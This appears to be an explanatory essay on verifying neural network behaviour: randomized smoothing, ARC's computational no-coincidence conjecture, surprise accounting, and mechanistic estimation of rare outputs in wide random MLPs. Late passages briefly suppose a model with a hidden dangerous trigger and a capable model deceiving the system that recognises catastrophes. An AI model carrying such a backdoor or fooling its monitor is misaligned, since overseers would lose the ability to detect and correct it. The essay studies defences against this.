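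The method needs no relaxation and works on networks of any size, since it only runs them. Averaging over noise also smooths out small regions of bad behaviour that a finite list of tests can miss. But the certificate applies only to g, which is usually less accurate than f because noise hides detail. Each certificate also has a 5 per cent chance of error, so people who certify thousands of images usually require higher confidence. The guarantee covers only one ball around one input. Versions for text replace random words instead of adding Gaussian noise, but a completely rewritten prompt lies far outside any such neighbourhood.

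### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI alignment theory, wants to weaken soundness without relying on samples. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. The center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise statement about circuits.

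A circuit is reversible if every gate is a one-to-one function, so that the whole circuit merely shuffles its possible inputs. Take reversible circuits C on strings of 3n bits, and let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros has an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If C behaved like a random shuffle, each of them would have a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of an output ending in n zeros, so the chance that none does would be about

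(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. About 1,024 of them should have outputs that do too, and the chance that none do is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have this property for an obvious reason, such as the circuit that flips every bit, which turns the final zeros into ones.

The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which receives a reversible circuit C and an advice string π, with two properties.

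1. For every C that satisfies P, there is an advice string π, of length polynomial in the size of C, with which V accepts.
2. For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes V accept.

Sufficient certificates are usually sound but incomplete, and this reverses that. The first condition makes V complete, given the right advice. The second replaces soundness with a limit on how many random circuits V may accept, so V can accept a circuit that violates P. If no advice string works, the circuit violates P, but acceptance shows only that the circuit has some unusual structure. Nearly all acceptances of random circuits could be wrong, because V may accept up to one in a hundred of them and P presumably holds for far fewer.

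Some wrong acceptances are unavoidable. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no discernible pattern. On average, one of the 2ⁿ relevant patterns of those 2n bits has an output ending in n zeros, so P holds with probability about 1/e, or 37 per cent. V must accept every such circuit that satisfies P. If no detectable feature distinguishes these circuits from the other 63 per cent, V must accept those too.

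An earlier version of the conjecture concerned circuits that output 1 on every input. The Alignment Research Center dropped it partly because a verifier could succeed without advice by running the circuit on a few random inputs. Such sampling fails for P because, for a typical circuit that violates P, only about one in 2ⁿ of the relevant inputs shows the violation.

### Why it is weaker than NP = co-NP

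Deciding whether P(C) holds is co-NP-hard. Any circuit B that maps n bits to one bit can be used to build a reversible circuit on three n-bit blocks x, y and z. The new circuit leaves the blocks unchanged if B(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z if B(x) = 0. When z is all zeros, the output ends in n zeros exactly when B(x) = 1. So the new circuit satisfies P if and only if no input makes B output 1, which is a standard co-NP-complete question.

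If V had to reject every circuit that violates P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = co-NP, which most specialists, including the conjecture's proposers, think is false. The proposers think that lowering the requirement from 100 to 99 per cent makes a large difference. Almost every string of ten million random bits has between 49.9 and 50.1 per cent zeros, but a few do not. Similarly, V only has to detect that a circuit has structure that might produce P, without determining whether P holds.

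### A case with a proof

An earlier version of the principle, for triangle counts instead of circuits, turned out to be true. It concerns random networks with three groups of n points, where each pair of points from different groups is linked with probability 1/√n. A triangle has one point in each group. For n = 10,000, the average number of triangles is about a million, with a standard deviation of about 2,000. A network counts as an outrageous coincidence if it has more than n^(1.75 + ε) triangles, for some fixed ε > 0. Ignoring ε, that threshold is 10 million, thousands of standard deviations above the mean. The verifier must run in linear time, because a verifier allowed any polynomial running time could count the triangles directly.

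One proof uses the eigenvalue methods of the first section.

1. Write the links between each two groups as an n × n matrix of zeros and ones, and subtract p from every entry. Call the results A, B and C. Unless the number of links is itself abnormal, which V can check directly, the surplus of triangles is essentially the trace of ABC.
2. This trace is at most the largest singular value of A times the root sums of squares of B and C, which are each about n^0.75.
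3. In a random network, the largest singular value of A is of order n^0.25. The trace then cannot exceed the order of n^1.75.
4. So if there are more than n^(1.75 + ε) triangles, one of the matrices has an abnormally large singular value. The advice consists of two unit vectors u and v for which uᵀAv is too large. V computes this number with one pass through the links.

Such advice exists for every network with a surplus of triangles, but for almost no random network. V also accepts some networks that have a dense patch between two groups and no surplus of triangles, so it is not sound, which the conjecture allows. Similar results hold for longer cycles and for the permanent of a matrix. The proposers concluded that these settings were too simple to test the principle and moved on to circuits.

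### Objections

The conjecture's proposers say that many theoretical computer scientists doubt it. One objection is that most mathematical truths are arbitrary. For example, a small program may stop after exactly 100 steps with no explanation shorter than the run itself, and Gödel showed that some short theorems have only enormously long proofs.

The reply is that P is too improbable to be an accident of this kind. The Alignment Research Center suggests considering random circuits with n² layers of n gates. For n = 30, there are at most about 10^249,000 such circuits, and the estimated chance that a random shuffle satisfies P is about 10^−466,000,000, so chance alone should not produce even one example. In informal experiments, the small circuits that satisfied P also had obvious structure. This is a reasonable argument for expecting some reason behind every case. It is a less convincing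 argument for the claim that matters, which is that the reason always fits into a polynomial-length string that a fast algorithm can use.

The conjecture will also be hard to settle. If fewer than 1 per cent of random circuits satisfy P, refuting the conjecture would prove that NP ≠ co-NP, and hence that P ≠ NP. If the conjecture is true, the Alignment Research Center expects that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute it. The verifier might also meet both conditions through some trick, without explaining anything.

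In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) look for a neural network version of the conjecture. They need random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, since otherwise a striking pattern might not be a coincidence. Ordinary ReLU networks don't qualify, because after one layer two perpendicular inputs already have a correlation of 1/π, or about 0.32, and this tends to 1 as layers are added. Subtracting 1/√(2π), about 0.4, from each ReLU gives it a mean of zero, and in sufficiently wide networks the correlations then shrink exponentially with depth. Their proposed property is that no input in a given set produces an output whose entries are all negative. They argue that if the conjecture fails, inscrutable circuits may be common and we should expect to find them inside AI models.

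### Heuristic explanations and surprise accounting

The conjecture doesn't specify what a good advice string would contain. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes heuristic explanations, which assume that parts of a system are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. Most people use this kind of assumption to estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, which nobody has proved.

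The Center funded work on compact proofs but considers proofs about large networks unworkable in the long run, because worst-case bounds on small errors add up. A heuristic explanation estimates these errors instead of bounding them. For the type of transformer that Gross and colleagues studied, the Center's estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven lower bounds were.

The conclusion of a heuristic explanation is open to revision, because someone may later find a structure that the explanation missed. Surprise accounting measures how much an explanation has left unexplained. It counts surprise in bits, where an event of probability q has log₂(1/q) bits of surprise. It adds the surprise of the coincidences that the explanation itself points to and the surprise that remains once one accepts the explanation.

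The Alignment Research Center illustrates this with a logic circuit that outputs TRUE on all 256 combinations of its eight inputs. A final OR gate joins the circuit's top and bottom halves.

| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
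| Also, each AND in one half faces an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is like a coin toss and takes 1 bit to describe. An OR gate outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, so taking it into account reduces this to log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits per output. The NOT gates make the two halves slightly anticorrelated, but describing their pattern takes almost as many bits as it saves. Including the AND and OR gates as well shows that the bottom half is the exact negation of the top half, so one of them is always true.

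The last explanation is a proof, while the two before it only make the result less surprising. One can judge whether a better explanation remains to be found by comparing the total with the amount of selection that produced the circuit. For a trained network, this means following the training, so the Center expects to build explanations alongside it, partly to catch planted backdoors.

### The matching sampling principle

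An estimate without a proof needs another standard of quality. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* proposes that an estimate computed from a network's weights should predict its average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation.

Let the network take a context c and a random input x. The principle is that every architecture has an estimator, and every setting of the weights has an explanation at most a constant times as long as the weights, such that the estimator meets three conditions for every tolerance ε.

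1. It takes at most a constant times as long as running the network 1/ε² times.
2. Its squared error in estimating the average over x is, averaged over random contexts, no larger than that of 1/ε² random samples.
3. It is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces the estimate from the network's structure.

Without the context, the explanation could contain the answer. The third condition has no formal definition, but an example illustrates it. Suppose the known structure of a network with n input bits suggests an average output of 0, and the estimator then checks 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic estimator has to return 100/2ⁿ because it has no information connecting those 100 inputs to the rest.

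An example suggests why such an estimator could at least match sampling. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 on 49 per cent of its inputs, but a naive calculation gives 50 per cent. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If it arises because several gates share an input, the explanation can include that fact. If it arises because only ten input bits matter and their 1,024 combinations happen to split unevenly, the explanation can list those bits, and the estimator can check the combinations itself. Here the estimator does only about as well as sampling, so the principle is limited to matching it. The Alignment Research Center hopes that an estimator that always at least matches sampling will do far better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

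A further version requires an algorithm that finds the explanation in about the time that training takes. Neither version requires the estimator to check that the explanation is correct. A recipient who did not watch the training would have to trust whoever supplied the explanation, whereas anyone can check a sufficient certificate.

### Results for random networks

By late 2025, the Alignment Research Center had mechanistic methods that competed with sampling on several random problems, including estimating the volume where random half-spaces overlap and the permanent of a matrix of random signs. The main result for neural networks came in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). It covers multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a type of feed-forward network, with n units in every layer and independent Gaussian weights.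 Its method estimates the average output over Gaussian inputs without running the network on any of them.

For example, the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x|. When x is a standard Gaussian, each ReLU has a mean of 1/√(2π), so the network's average output is 2/√(2π), or about 0.798. The average of 100 random samples would typically be off by about 0.06.

In deeper networks, the values that enter a layer are only approximately Gaussian. Wu and colleagues describe their distribution by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances, and the higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian. Their algorithm starts with the cumulants of the input and updates them layer by layer. It uses an exact formula for multiplication by a weight matrix, and it replaces each ReLU with a polynomial that fits it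 well where the incoming values usually lie. If the algorithm keeps cumulants up to order K, the mean squared error shrinks like 1/nᴷ as the width n grows.

For a fixed depth, the best version reaches a given small error about n times faster than sampling. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. At width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they fell behind sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the unoptimised code often takes longer to run than sampling.

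Depth is the main weakness. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ for L hidden layers of width n. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the first phase of this public contest used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, so L/n was 1/8, and the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. The second phase, which closes on 17 October 2026, uses networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep. Their L/n is 1/64, the same as for the four-layer networks on which cumulants did well, but sampling may still do better, depending on the unknown constants.

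### Rare harmful outputs

The method's advantage over sampling is larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU of a four-layer network with a threshold, so that the average became the probability that a value exceeds 3. Their algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. With that many samples, sampling does worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. The algorithm had a typical relative error below 30 per cent for probabilities near 2 in a million. It beat every other method tested for probabilities down to about 2 in 100 million, which is still well above one in a billion.

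If something similar worked for trained models, it could detect dangers that no feasible test would reach. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Observing it would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but someone who knows this structure could estimate the three probabilities separately, using about 3 million samples in total, and multiply them. The Alignment Research Center also considers a model that becomes dangerous when its prompt contains the factors of a particular 2,048-bit number. Testers can't feasibly find those factors, but an estimator that uses the model's weights might account for the danger.

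The estimate can also be used for training, because its gradient can be computed. A very rare disaster may never occur during ordinary training, which then can't correct for it, but training on the estimate could make the disaster less likely. So far, Wu and colleagues have only trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, and this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

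All these results depend on random weights. Training can make a few high-order cumulants important, but the algorithm drops them. The Alignment Research Center suspects that an explanation updated at every training step could identify which ones to keep, but it has not shown how. The accuracy guarantees are also averages over random networks, so they do not bound the error for any particular network. Finally, the method needs a formula for the input distribution, and none exists for real text.

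Even a perfect estimator would give only a probability, and a tiny probability of harm can still leave many harmful prompts for an attacker to find. The Alignment Research Center proposes to search for the distribution of inputs that makes catastrophes most likely, and to train the model against it. The guarantee would then better cover the inputs an attacker might choose, but only to the extent that the search finds them. The method also relies on a second system to recognise catastrophes, which a more capable model might learn to deceive.
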